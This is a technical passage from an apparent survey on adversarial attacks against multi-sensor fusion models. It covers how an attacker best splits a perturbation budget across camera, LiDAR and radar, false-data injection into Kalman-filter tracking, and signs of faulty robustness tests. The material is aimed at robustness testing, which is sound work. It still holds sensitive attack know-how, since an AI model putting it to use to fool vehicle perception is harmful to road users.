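Sensitivity also depends on how many values a sensor delivers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew with the square root of the number of values, so sensitivity under the same ℓ∞ limit was about 8 times as high for the largest images as for the smallest. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, and strong adversarial training weakened the effect. The experiments did not include fusion models, but a camera with 4.32 million values may well look more sensitive than a radar with a few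 hundred returns partly because it delivers more values.

### The best split for each budget shape

Suppose the sensitivities are 6 for the camera, 3 for the LiDAR and 2 for the radar, and the total budget is 1. An attack's gain is how much it reduces the correct answer's margin. If the clean margin is 6.5, an attack succeeds once its gain exceeds 6.5.

Separate caps are the easiest case because the attacker uses each cap in full. Every sensitivity is positive or zero, so more perturbation never reduces the gain. If each cap is 1, the gain is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. If the attacker may change at most two sensors, each by up to 1, the best pair is the camera and the LiDAR, with a gain of 6 + 3 = 9.

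Under a shared sum, moving 0.1 from the LiDAR to the camera costs 0.3 and earns 0.6. Such a move pays as long as any budget remains on a less sensitive sensor, so the attacker ends with everything on the camera and a gain of 6. In symbols,

$$\sum_i G_i a_i \;\le\; G_{\max}\sum_i a_i \;\le\; G_{\max}.$$

If two sensors tie for the highest sensitivity, any division between those two is equally good.

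A shared sum of squares changes the price of small perturbations. An attacker who has spent everything on the camera can free 1% of the squared budget by reducing the camera perturbation from 1 to 0.995, which costs 0.03. The same 1% buys a LiDAR perturbation of 0.1, which earns 0.3. It therefore always pays to spend at least a little on every sensor to which the model is sensitive. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best split:

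$$\sum_i G_i a_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i G_i^2}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad\text{with equality when}\quad a_i = \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j G_j^2}} .$$

In the example, the square root is $\sqrt{36+9+4} = 7$. The attacker spends 6/7 on the camera, 3/7 on the LiDAR and 2/7 on the radar, and the gain is 7.

| Budget | Camera only | Uniform | Proportional to sensitivity | Best possible |
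|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sum of 1 | 6 | 3.67 | 4.45 | 6 (camera only) |
| Shared sum of squares of 1 | 6 | 6.35 | 7 | 7 (proportional) |

With a margin of 6.5, every attack under the shared sum fails. Under the shared sum of squares, the camera-only attack and the uniform split also fail, and only the optimal split changes the output. A tester who tried only the first two would wrongly report that the model is robust at this budget. The attack can succeed without the radar, because the best split between the camera and the LiDAR alone gains $\sqrt{45}$, or 6.71, which also exceeds the margin.

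Attack code doesn't always need an explicit rule for splitting the budget. If the budget limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation across all the sensors' scaled inputs, the best first-order perturbation is the joint gradient rescaled to that limit. Each sensor's share is then proportional to its sensitivity. The tester only has to scale the inputs by their reference amounts beforehand.

The optimal split depends as much on those reference amounts, which set the conversion between colour levels and metres, as on the model. If the tester raises the LiDAR's reference amount from 10 to 30 cm, the LiDAR's sensitivity rises from 3 to 9. The best attack under the shared sum then moves from the camera to the LiDAR, and the best gain under the shared sum of squares rises from 7 to 11.

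Weighted splits lie between the uniform one and the concentrated one. To divide their shared budget, Zhang and colleagues first compute proportional weights, $w_i = G_i/\sum_j G_j$, and then adjust how concentrated they are with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares:

$$w_i' = \frac{e^{w_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the shares nearly equal, and a temperature near zero puts everything on the most sensitive modality. In the example, the shares and gains are:

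| Rule | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Softmax, $T = 0.5$ | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 4.22 |
| Proportional | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 4.45 |
| Softmax, $T = 0.1$ | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 5.72 |
| Camera only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues use $T = 0.5$ in their main experiments, which in this example spreads the budget more evenly than the proportional weights fed into the formula would. Those weights never differ by more than 1, so at this temperature the largest share is at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the smallest, however unequal the sensitivities are.

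Concentrating the budget on one sensor is risky because the attacker may have ranked the sensors wrongly. If the radar actually has sensitivity 6 and the camera 2, putting the whole budget on the camera gains 2, the proportional split gains 3, and the uniform split gains 3.67. A tester can avoid this risk by attacking each sensor in turn with the full budget and keeping the strongest result, which takes three runs for three sensors.

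### How much a joint attack can add

Under a shared sum, the best joint attack is a single-sensor attack, so spreading the budget adds nothing to first order. Under a shared sum of squares it adds something, but the amount has a limit. With $n$ sensors, no squared sensitivity exceeds $G_{\max}^2$, so

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i G_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{n\,G_{\max}^2} \;=\; \sqrt{n}\;G_{\max}.$$

The left side is the gain of the best joint attack, and $G_{\max}$ is the gain of the best single-sensor attack with the same budget. The joint attack can therefore be at most 1.41 times as strong with two sensors and 1.73 times as strong with three. It reaches this limit only when all the sensitivities are equal. In the example the ratio is 7/6, or 1.17, because the model is much more sensitive to the camera than to any other sensor.

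A joint attack with a uniform split can be weaker than the best single-sensor attack, even under a shared sum of squares. Its gain is $\sum_i G_i/\sqrt{n}$, so with two sensors it beats that attack only if the weaker sensitivity is at least 41% of the stronger one. In the three-sensor example, the uniform split beats the camera-only attack by just 6%. If a uniform joint attack fails to beat a single-sensor attack, this therefore doesn't show that attacking several sensors is useless, because the split may have been poor.

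The same factor of $\sqrt{2}$ appears in the bounds on safe perturbations, discussed earlier, from *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*. The bound for an attack on both modalities is at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the bound for an attack on the more sensitive modality alone. Both bounds are guaranteed minimums for the perturbation an attacker needs, so their ratio is only a guide to the ratio between the perturbations that succeed.

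The paper's experiments are consistent with the limit. On the dataset of 31 human actions, a joint ℓ2 PGD attack of size 0.5 cut accuracy from 64.3% to 26.8%. The sound-only attack mentioned earlier had size 1.0 and cut accuracy to 11.0%. Because the budgets differ, these accuracies alone don't show that attacking both modalities is less effective than attacking one. If 0.5 limits the whole perturbation, the first-order model predicts that the joint attack can gain no more than a single-modality attack of size 0.71. The sound-only attack did more damage than the joint attack for all ten training methods in the comparison, but this is a weak test of the limit because the sound-only attack was twice the size.

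The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ holds only when the gains from attacking each sensor add up. It fails for a vehicle that reports a car whenever either of two sensors detects one. Hiding the car from only one sensor gains the attacker nothing, so no multiple of the single-sensor gain bounds the gain from attacking both.

### The same problem in target tracking

Engineers who study false data in tracking systems have solved the allocation problem too, without neural networks. Lu and Niu (2017), in *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation*, considered a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates an object's position and velocity by combining a prediction from its past motion with new measurements. When several sensors all measure position, the filter in effect uses a weighted average of their readings, with weights

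$$c_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of sensor $i$'s noise. The attacker adds random errors with variances $v_i$ to the readings, and the sum of these variances, called the power, may not exceed a fixed total. Lu and Niu assume that the filter doesn't suspect an attack. They justify the limit by noting that lower power makes detection less likely.

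If the errors at different sensors are independent, they increase the variance of the average by $\sum_i c_i^2 v_i$. This is linear in the power spent on each sensor, so the shared-sum result applies, and the attacker puts all the power on the sensor with the largest coefficient. This is the most accurate sensor, because the filter gives it the most weight.

If the errors rise and fall together, they add up before squaring, and the variance increases by $\big(\sum_i c_i\sqrt{v_i}\big)^2$. The limit on power is now a shared sum of squares of the error sizes $\sqrt{v_i}$, and the best sizes are in proportion to the coefficients. Lu and Niu's numerical example has two sensors with noise variances of 3 and 4, which makes the coefficients 4/7 and 3/7, and a total power of 3,000. Their formulas then give the following increases in variance:

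| Split of the power | Independent errors | Coordinated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All on the more accurate sensor | 980 | 980 |
| Equal | 765 | 1,500 |
| Error sizes proportional to coefficients | 825 | 1,531 |

With coordinated errors, the optimal split is only 2% better than an equal split, because the two sensors are nearly equally accurate. Coordinating the errors matters far more, raising the variance by 56%, or the typical size of the error by 25%, compared with the best attack that uses independent errors. Simulations by Lu and Niu also show that the optimal coordinated attack does significantly more damage than the best independent one.

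If an attacker computes every sensor's perturbation from one loss gradient, the attack resembles the coordinated case, since each perturbation increases the same loss. Injecting errors into each sensor without regard to the others is closer to the independent case. Whether spreading the perturbation across sensors helps the attacker depends on which case applies, even with the same limit on total power.

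The preference for attacking the most accurate sensor doesn't depend much on how the tester scales the budget. In the earlier example of a LiDAR with an error of 2 cm and a radar with an error of 50 cm, the filter would give the LiDAR 625 times the radar's weight. If the tester measures the budget in metres of false distance, a metre added to the LiDAR reading therefore shifts the filter's estimate 625 times as far as a metre added to the radar reading. If the tester measures it in multiples of each sensor's noise, the same budget lets the attacker move the radar reading 25 times as far as the LiDAR reading, but attacking the LiDAR still shifts the estimate 25 times as far. A deep fusion network has no such formula for its weights, so its most accurate sensor need not be the best target.

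### Caps on individual sensors

An attacker can't put the whole budget on one sensor if that sensor's cap is smaller than the budget. With a shared budget of 1 and a cap on each sensor, the best split fills the most sensitive sensor to its cap, then moves on to the next. This is optimal because moving budget from the LiDAR to the camera gains the attacker 3 per unit as long as the camera is below its cap.

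| Cap per sensor | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

As the caps tighten, the optimal split approaches the uniform one. At a cap of 1/3, the two splits are identical, so knowing the sensitivities no longer helps the attacker.

Shirian and Vadaei studied this problem within a single image, with pixels in place of sensors. Their attacker may change the values by 4/255 on average, and the caps on individual values average 12/255, so using the full budget means changing at least about a third of the image. They measured each pixel's importance by the gradient on the clean image. They then added a reward to the attack's objective for changing pixels of above-average importance and a matching penalty for changing the rest, without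 altering the limits.

On each of ten image classifiers trained to be robust, the guided attack succeeded more often than the best of three standard attacks under the same limits, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. The standard attacks put 10.6% to 11.3% of their perturbation on the most important 10% of locations, which is close to a uniform split, while the guided attack put 19.2% to 30.4% there. With caps of 12 and an average budget of 4, a tenth of the image can hold at most about 30% of the perturbation, so on some models the guided attack had nearly filled the most important locations, as the linear theory recommends.

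When Shirian and Vadaei separated the effects, an uneven split helped somewhat on its own, and choosing the locations by the model's gradient helped further. They also report that a version of ℓ1-APGD, an existing attack specialised for this kind of shared budget, remains stronger than theirs in separate comparisons. Their results show that ordinary attacks can use a shared budget inefficiently, but they do not establish the best way to split it and do not directly address budgets shared between different sensors.

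### Detectors that force the attacker to spread out

A defender can impose caps too. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 sensors that all measure a vehicle's position, and the attacker can replace the readings of some of them with any values. The defender first predicts what an unattacked sensor should report and rejects readings that are too far from the prediction. An attacker who knows this rule pulls the estimate as far as possible by placing every false reading just inside the same edge of the accepted range.

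The second check tests the distribution of the remaining readings. It divides the accepted range into narrow bins, sets a limit for each based on how many readings it normally contains in clean data, and removes any excess. The attacker can no longer put all the false readings at the edge of the range. The best remaining attack fills the free space in the bins, starting with the most damaging. It also replaces the honest readings farthest from the false ones, since losing those moves the estimate most.

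Fang and colleagues call this a water-filling attack. The calculation is the same as in the table of caps, except that it divides a number of false readings among bins instead of a perturbation budget among sensors. The next table gives the error of the position estimate at one noise level, in units of 0.00001 of their normalised measure. The percentage for the second check is its confidence level, and a lower percentage means tighter limits on the bins.

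| Defence | No attack | 10 false sensors | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 2.3 | 21.0 | 40.9 | 61.2 | 83.4 |
| Both checks, 80% | 4.2 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Both checks, 60% | 5.2 | 12.9 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Both checks, 40% | 7.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

With only the first check, the damage grows almost in proportion to the number of false sensors. With the second check at 60%, the damage stops growing at 20 false sensors, because the attacker has used up the harmful bins. The checks also discard genuine readings, which more than doubles the error on clean data.

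The bin limits don't explain all of the improvement. The versions with both checks also accept a narrower range, covering 80% of normal readings instead of 99.9%. With 10 false sensors, the error is 12.9 whether the second check is set at 80% or 60%, so much of the improvement there probably comes from the narrower range. The method also needs dozens of interchangeable sensors. A vehicle with one LiDAR and a few radars has too few readings of the same quantity to fill a histogram.

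### Diminishing returns

Even without caps, a sensor may yield less for each further unit of perturbation, as when the damage from Zhou and colleagues' camera distortions levelled off. Suppose that spending $a$ on a sensor with sensitivity $G$ gains

$$G\,a - 5a^2 .$$

The first small amount still adds $G$ per unit of budget, but each further increase adds less than the one before. An attacker who uses only the camera should now stop at 0.6, where the gain peaks at 1.8. Spending the whole budget of 1 on the camera would reduce the gain to 1.

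For the best split under a shared sum, each sensor that receives any budget must offer the same return on the next unit. Otherwise the attacker could gain by moving some budget from the sensor with the lower return to the one with the higher return. The return on the next unit is $G_i - 10a_i$, so

$$6 - 10a_1 \;=\; 3 - 10a_2 \;=\; 2 - 10a_3 \;=\; \mu, \qquad a_1+a_2+a_3 = 1 .$$

Adding the three expressions gives $11 - 10 = 3\mu$, so $\mu$ is 1/3. The best split is 0.567 for the camera, 0.267 for the LiDAR and 0.167 for the radar.

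| Split | Gain |
|---|---|
| Best single sensor (0.6 on the camera) | 1.80 |
| Uniform | 2.00 |
| Proportional to sensitivity | 2.430 |
| Optimal | 2.433 |

The uniform split now beats the best single-sensor attack, though it lost by a wide margin when returns were constant. The proportional split does almost as well as the optimal one. This result supports proportional weights under a shared sum better than the first-order formula does, because that formula puts the whole budget on one sensor.

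The best number of sensors to attack depends on the budget. Up to 0.3, it is best to attack only the camera, because the gain per additional unit of budget spent there is still at least 3. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the best attack adds the LiDAR, and above 0.5 it also adds the radar. Any budget beyond 1.1 goes unused. A tester who finds that attacking a second sensor adds nothing at a small budget can't assume the same holds at a larger one.

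Engineers call this water-filling. The name comes from picturing the sensors as connected tanks with floors at different heights. Water fills the deepest tank first and reaches the others as the level rises.

Lu and Niu obtained the classic version when they changed the attacker's goal. The results above maximise the sum of the variances of the position and velocity errors. They also considered an attacker who maximises the determinant of the error matrix, which measures the area of the region where the object might be. In the case of one sensor that measures both position and velocity, the attacker maximises

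$$\sum_i \log(1 + \xi_i v_i)$$

for a fixed total power $\sum_i v_i$. The index $i$ here stands for independent combinations of position and velocity errors, and $\xi_i$ measures how strongly each one affects the estimate. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, and the solution is

$$v_i = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\xi_i}\Big),$$

where $1/\lambda$ is the water level that uses up the budget. If there were three such combinations with $\xi$ of 6, 3 and 2 and a total power of 1, the floors would be at 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the water level at 2/3. The powers would be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This split multiplies the determinant by 10.7, compared with 10 for a uniform split and 7 for putting everything on the strongest combination.

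The best split depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Lu and Niu searched numerically for the best split of a power of 3,000 for two sensors that each measure position and velocity. They multiplied each velocity error by the time between measurements to convert it into a distance, so that both kinds of error were on the same scale. An attacker who maximises the sum of the variances puts about 95% of the power into the position readings. One who maximises the area of the error region puts 57% into position and the rest into velocity.

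## Measuring sensor sensitivity and running weighted attacks

A tester with full access to a fusion model can measure the model's sensitivity to every sensor with a single gradient computation. A weighted attack uses those sensitivities to set a separate perturbation limit for each sensor, then runs ordinary PGD within those limits.

### From one backward pass to limits for PGD

The tester runs the model on a clean input, computes the loss, and runs one backward pass, as in training, to get the gradient for every input value. Each sensor's score is the size of its part of the gradient multiplied by its reference amount. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives that sensor's weight. The table shows this calculation for an invented model whose sensors share a budget of 1.

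| | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference amount | 2 levels | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| Size of gradient | 0.4 per level | 3 per metre | 0.2 per metre |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Limit for PGD | 1.33 levels | 2.5 cm | 4.2 cm |

The size of the gradient is its dual norm, described earlier, so the scores depend on the kind of limit. Suppose two sensors both have a gradient of length 1, but the first sensor's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 values and the second's sits on a single value. Under ℓ2 limits, the sensors are equally sensitive. Under equal ℓ∞ limits, the gradient's size is the sum of its absolute values, which is 100 for the first sensor and 1 for the second.

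The tester can also let PGD find the split by projecting the whole perturbation back onto the shared budget after each step. Shirian and Vadaei do this for the pixels of one image. They clip each value to its own cap, clip to the valid range, and then shrink the total to fit the budget. Replacing this sequence with an exact projection changed the attack's success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

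A detector's loss adds up contributions from many objects, so the camera gradient may come mostly from one car and the LiDAR gradient from another. The two perturbations then don't reinforce each other. *Band Together* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in recommender systems, where the gradients for a product's image and its text come mainly from different groups of users. Scoring and attacking one object at a time would avoid this problem in detectors.

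### Fixed weights, weights per input and a search over splits

Fixed weights come from averaging the scores over many inputs. They suit an attacker who has to prepare before seeing the scene, and they make a test easy to repeat. But averaging can hide large differences between inputs. If the camera scores 0.9 and the LiDAR 0.1 on half the inputs, and the reverse on the other half, both average 0.5. Splitting a shared total of 1 evenly between the two sensors then gains 0.5 on every input, while an attacker who recomputes the scores and puts the whole total on the more sensitive sensor each time gains 0.9.

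Sensors seem to vary in importance from object to object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m, and LiDAR dominated more strongly behind the vehicle than in front of it. These results give a reason to recompute the weights, but they don't prove that doing so helps, because they come from clean data and a sensor's usefulness is a poor guide to the harm an attacker can do through it.

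Fixed weights may not carry over between detectors either. *AdvMTO* (2026) simulated objects with adversarial colours and shapes, and fed detectors the altered camera view, the altered LiDAR points or both. The LiDAR change lowered the object's score more on BEVFusion, while the camera change lowered it more on DeepInteraction. Changing both had the largest effect on both detectors. The comparison between sensors is uneven because the camera change covered only the front camera, while the LiDAR change covered the current sweep and all the earlier ones, but this doesn't easily explain why the order reversed between detectors.

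The idea of weighted limits is older than these tests. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replaced the usual limit on a perturbation with

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

If the matrix $\Omega$ is diagonal, a feature changed on its own may move by up to $\epsilon/\Omega_{ii}$, so dividing by reference amounts is the special case $\Omega_{ii} = 1/s_i$. Erdemir and colleagues set the weights once per dataset and allowed larger changes to more important features. They measured importance either by each feature's correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which estimate how much a feature contributes to the output. They used the limits for adversarial training on malware, credit and spam data, not on sensor data. They also chose $\epsilon$ for each method so that the average perturbation had about the same ℓ2 size,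 which would be a useful precaution in any comparison of splits.

Their projection is less suitable for dividing a budget among sensors. It follows the ordinary gradient and, if the perturbation leaves the permitted region, shrinks all of it by the same factor, so the split among sensors does not change. For example, two features might have equal gradients of 1, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\Omega_{ii}$ of 1 and 2. Under an ℓ2 limit, shrinking changes both features by 0.45, for a gain of 0.89. The best perturbation is proportional to the gradient divided by $\Omega_{ii}^2$, which changes them by 0.89 and 0.22, for a gain of 1.12. Scaling the inputs beforehand, as described earlier, avoids the problem.

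A tester can search over splits without relying on the scores, by running PGD at several splits and keeping the strongest result for each input. With three sensors and shares in steps of a quarter, there are 15 splits, so 50-step PGD needs 750 backward passes per input, compared with 51 for a weighted attack with one probe. A smaller search tries each sensor alone, the uniform split and the proportional split, which takes five runs.

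A search also gets more attempts than a single attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven computational budgets among the reasons robustness tests mislead. If a joint attack gets 15 runs, the single-sensor attack it is compared with should also get 15, from different starting points.

### The vulnerability-aware attack

The vulnerability-aware attack of Zhang and colleagues (November 2025) is the clearest published test of weights recomputed from gradients. It scores each modality by multiplying its gradient norm by its feature norm, $v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\,\|x_m\|$, and converts the scores into weights $w_m$ with the softmax described earlier. A low temperature $T$ makes the attack nearly single-sensor, and a high $T$ makes the weights nearly uniform. The perturbation to each modality can be as large as $w_m\lambda\|x_m\|$, where $\lambda$ is the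 attack strength.

To first order, the attack gains $\lambda\sum_m w_m v_m$. Because the weights must sum to 1, this is $\lambda$ times a weighted average of the scores, which is largest when the whole budget goes to the most vulnerable modality. Weights proportional to the scores would be optimal only if the squares of the weights had to sum to 1. Softmax weights are even further from the first-order optimum. With three modalities and $T = 0.5$, the value in the main experiments, no modality can receive more than 79% of the budget, even if the other two have no effect on the loss.

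Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos with picture, sound and text. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. The table compares one undefended model with four models given different kinds of adversarial training. Both versions of PGD take 10 steps.

| Model | Strength $\lambda$ | Uniform PGD | Weighted PGD | One weighted step |
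|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2 | 22.87% | 21.69% | 26.45% |
| FGSM-RS | 0.5 | 55.76% | 55.12% | 56.99% |
| FGSM-EP | 0.5 | 63.77% | 58.86% | 60.78% |
| FGSM-MEP | 0.5 | 63.79% | 58.65% | 60.41% |
| FGSM-PCO | 0.5 | 61.73% | 53.63% | 56.26% |

Weighting lowers accuracy by a further 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points in every case except the undefended model at strength 0.5, where uniform PGD already brings accuracy to zero. For three of the four defended models, one weighted step lowers accuracy more than ten uniform steps, so on those models the split matters more than the number of steps. On UR-FUNNY, a dataset for recognising humour, weighting lowers the defended models' robust accuracy by 1.7 to 5.4 points.

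Some of the gain may come from a larger perturbation. The weights of both attacks sum to 1, but uneven weights have a larger sum of squares. With three modalities, the joint ℓ2 norm of the scaled perturbations can be up to 39% larger for the weighted attack than for the uniform one. Comparing the attacks at equal ℓ2 size would separate this effect from the benefit of choosing the right modality.

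The main comparison also leaves out the attack that puts the full budget on one modality, although the first-order theory ranks that attack highest. Zhang and colleagues do run single-modality attacks and find that video is the most vulnerable input of the undefended CMU-MOSEI model, but they use these attacks to compare modalities and defences. It is therefore unclear whether the weighted attack is better than attacking video alone.

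All these attacks change features that encoders have already extracted from video, audio and text. There appears to be no equivalent test on cameras, LiDAR and radar that splits a shared budget by measured sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues studied similar sensors, but they used no gradients and explicitly excluded simultaneous attacks on the camera and the radar. *Fusion is Not Enough* used gradients to attack real camera-LiDAR detectors, but only through the camera, so there was no budget to split between sensors. The gains of 0.6 to 8.1 points therefore can't be used to predict the gains on a vehicle.

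### Why softer weights can work better over many steps

The first-order argument for attacking only one sensor holds near the clean input. At strength 0.5, an attack on a single modality can move its features by half their norm, to a point where the gradient may be quite different. The most sensitive sensor may saturate after a few steps, so the rest of its budget has little effect. A softer split keeps some budget on the other sensors in case this happens or the probe ranked the sensors wrongly. This split reduces the attack's effect only slightly if the sensors' scores are close, but by more if one sensor does dominate.

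Recomputing the weights during the attack could help, but if a sensor's limit falls from 2 cm to 1 cm halfway through, the projection discards half of a perturbation that PGD has already optimised. Trying several fixed temperatures and keeping the strongest result is simpler.

The best evidence that an attacker can follow the scores too closely comes from work on pixels within single images. Shirian and Vadaei varied the strength of the reward for attacking pixels that are important according to the clean gradient. The table shows results for one classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and one on ImageNet, which has larger ones.

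| Strength of reward | Success, CIFAR-10 | Share on top 10% of locations, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 29.1% | 41.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| 1.0 | 14.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |

On CIFAR-10, attack success doubles from 10.2% to 20.6% as the reward gets stronger and then falls to 14.7%, while the perturbation keeps getting more concentrated. Most of the concentration happens early. Between strengths 0.35 and 1.0, the share of the perturbation on the most important locations rises by only 2 points, yet success drops by 6, so concentration alone is unlikely to explain the drop. A strong reward probably makes the search use its steps to match a map drawn from the clean image instead of raising the loss. This fits Shirian and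 Vadaei's conclusion that the reward should guide the attack and not dominate it.

The best strength was 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on ImageNet, so a value tuned on one model may be wrong for another. The same is probably true of the temperature in a sensor attack.

Shirian and Vadaei also tried maps that carried no useful information. Shuffling the map at random still raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 10.2% to 14.2%, and inverting it, so that the attack favoured the least important pixels, raised success to 14.5%. The correct map reached 19.6% at the same reward strength, so nearly half of the improvement came from making the split uneven in any way. Testers can run the same control on sensor weights by assigning them to the wrong sensors. If the attack still beats the uniform one, the sensitivity scores don't account for all of the improvement.

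### Signs of a faulty test

If a sensor's sensitivity is measured wrongly, the results of a weighted attack can seem to confirm the error. For example, if a bug in the code hides the LiDAR's gradient, the LiDAR gets a low sensitivity score, which leads to a low weight and a tiny perturbation limit. The attack then does little damage through the LiDAR, and the tester reports that it is safe.

Many detectors preprocess LiDAR data by assigning each point to a grid cell, then counting the points in each cell or keeping the greatest height. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021) addresses this by replacing each cell's occupied-or-empty value with a smooth function of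 the points' positions when computing the gradient.

A LiDAR gradient can be misleading even when it is nonzero. Zhang, Hou and Yuan note that in detectors based on voxels, or 3D cells, all the points in a voxel receive the same gradient and so move together. Some points end up in different voxels, and the perturbation may no longer work once the detector reassigns them. The tester therefore has to run the complete pipeline, including voxel assignment, on the moved points.

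Camera pipelines have similar problems. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, retested a defence that compresses images as JPEGs, an operation without a usable gradient. The model's robust accuracy was 74% against an attack computed without the compression. It fell to 1% or less when they kept the compression in the forward pass and approximated it in the backward pass.

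Saturated outputs can erase the gradients for all sensors at once. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attributes zero gradients in ballot-reading models to extreme confidence and limited floating-point precision. In a fusion model, weights computed from such gradients would consist of rounding errors. Computing the gradient of the margin instead of the probability usually avoids this problem.

A tester can check each sensor's gradient against the model's actual behaviour. For a direction $v$ that changes only one sensor, the slope predicted by the gradient should match the slope measured with two small steps:

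$$v\cdot\nabla_x L \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} .$$

*DRIFT* (2025) applies this check to an image defence, with ten random directions per image, and reports mismatches of mostly 0.001 to 0.01. However, random directions are a weak check on large inputs. The median gradient length in that test was 1.67, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical slope in a random direction is only about 0.004. If the mismatches are absolute differences, not relative ones, they are about as large as the slopes. The check is better if it includes the gradient's own direction, where the slope should equal the gradient's length.

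The slope check can't detect a problem when the gradient is correctly zero, as it is when points stay within their grid cells. It also helps to try larger random changes to the sensor's readings. If these raise the loss while the score is near zero, the score doesn't reliably measure sensitivity to that sensor.

Another warning sign is a joint attack that does worse than a single-sensor attack it contains, meaning one whose every allowed change is also within the joint attack's limits. In the example at the start, the weighted attack may change the camera image by up to 1.33 levels, so it contains the camera-only attack with that limit but not the one with a limit of 2 levels. If the weighted attack does worse than the 1.33-level attack, the search failed, but if it does worse than only the 2-level attack, the split between sensors may just be poor.

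In Shirian and Vadaei's results, removing the caps on individual pixels lowered their attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 19.6% to 18.3%, even though it gave the attacker strictly more options. On another CIFAR-10 model, under the same limits, the specialised attack ℓ1-APGD reached 32.6% and theirs reached 18.0%, so their search was missing many successful perturbations. One remedy for a failing joint attack is to start it from the result of the best single-sensor attack it contains and return the strongest perturbation found during the search.

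Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last perturbation even if an earlier one had succeeded. In their retest of a defence that randomly transforms images, this affected 33% of the samples.

Each sensor needs a step size in proportion to its own limit. If the limits are 2 colour levels for the camera and 0.3 m for the LiDAR, a common step of 0.5 suits the camera but exceeds the LiDAR limit on the first step, while a common step of 0.01 suits the LiDAR but changes the image by only 0.1 colour levels after ten steps. The steps must also add up to enough distance, and this total differs widely between published tests.

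| Test | Steps | Step size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, multimodal features | 10 | 1/10 of limit | 1.0 times limit |
| *LiDAR-SHIELD*, segmentation | 40 | 1/40 of limit | 1.0 times limit |
| *LiDAR-SHIELD*, object detection | 40 | 1/30 of limit | 1.3 times limit |
| Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 20 | 1/4 of limit | 5.0 times limit |

With a total distance of 1.0, an attack that starts from the clean input reaches its limit only if every step points the same way, which leaves no distance for correcting its course. Both the uniform and the weighted PGD of Zhang and colleagues may therefore underestimate the possible damage. Adding steps can change a result completely, as when Pintor and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 100 for one defence and its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

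They also recommend running an attack without any limit. If the attacker may replace the whole input, a successful perturbation must exist, so a failed attack means the search is faulty. For a fusion model, this holds only when the attacker may replace the data from every sensor. If the model takes a majority vote of three sensors and two are unattacked, even an unlimited attack on the third may fail because the model is robust to it.

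Scores and loss curves can't replace running the attack. Durgule trained small classifiers on pictures of clothing and tracked PGD attacks on them step by step. Models with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradient directions were similarly steady from step to step. The models differed more clearly in how many steps PGD took to cause the first wrong answer. For a fusion model, a tester could record that number for each sensor, as long as each sensor's step size is the same fraction of its perturbation limit.

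## Attacking several sensors at once

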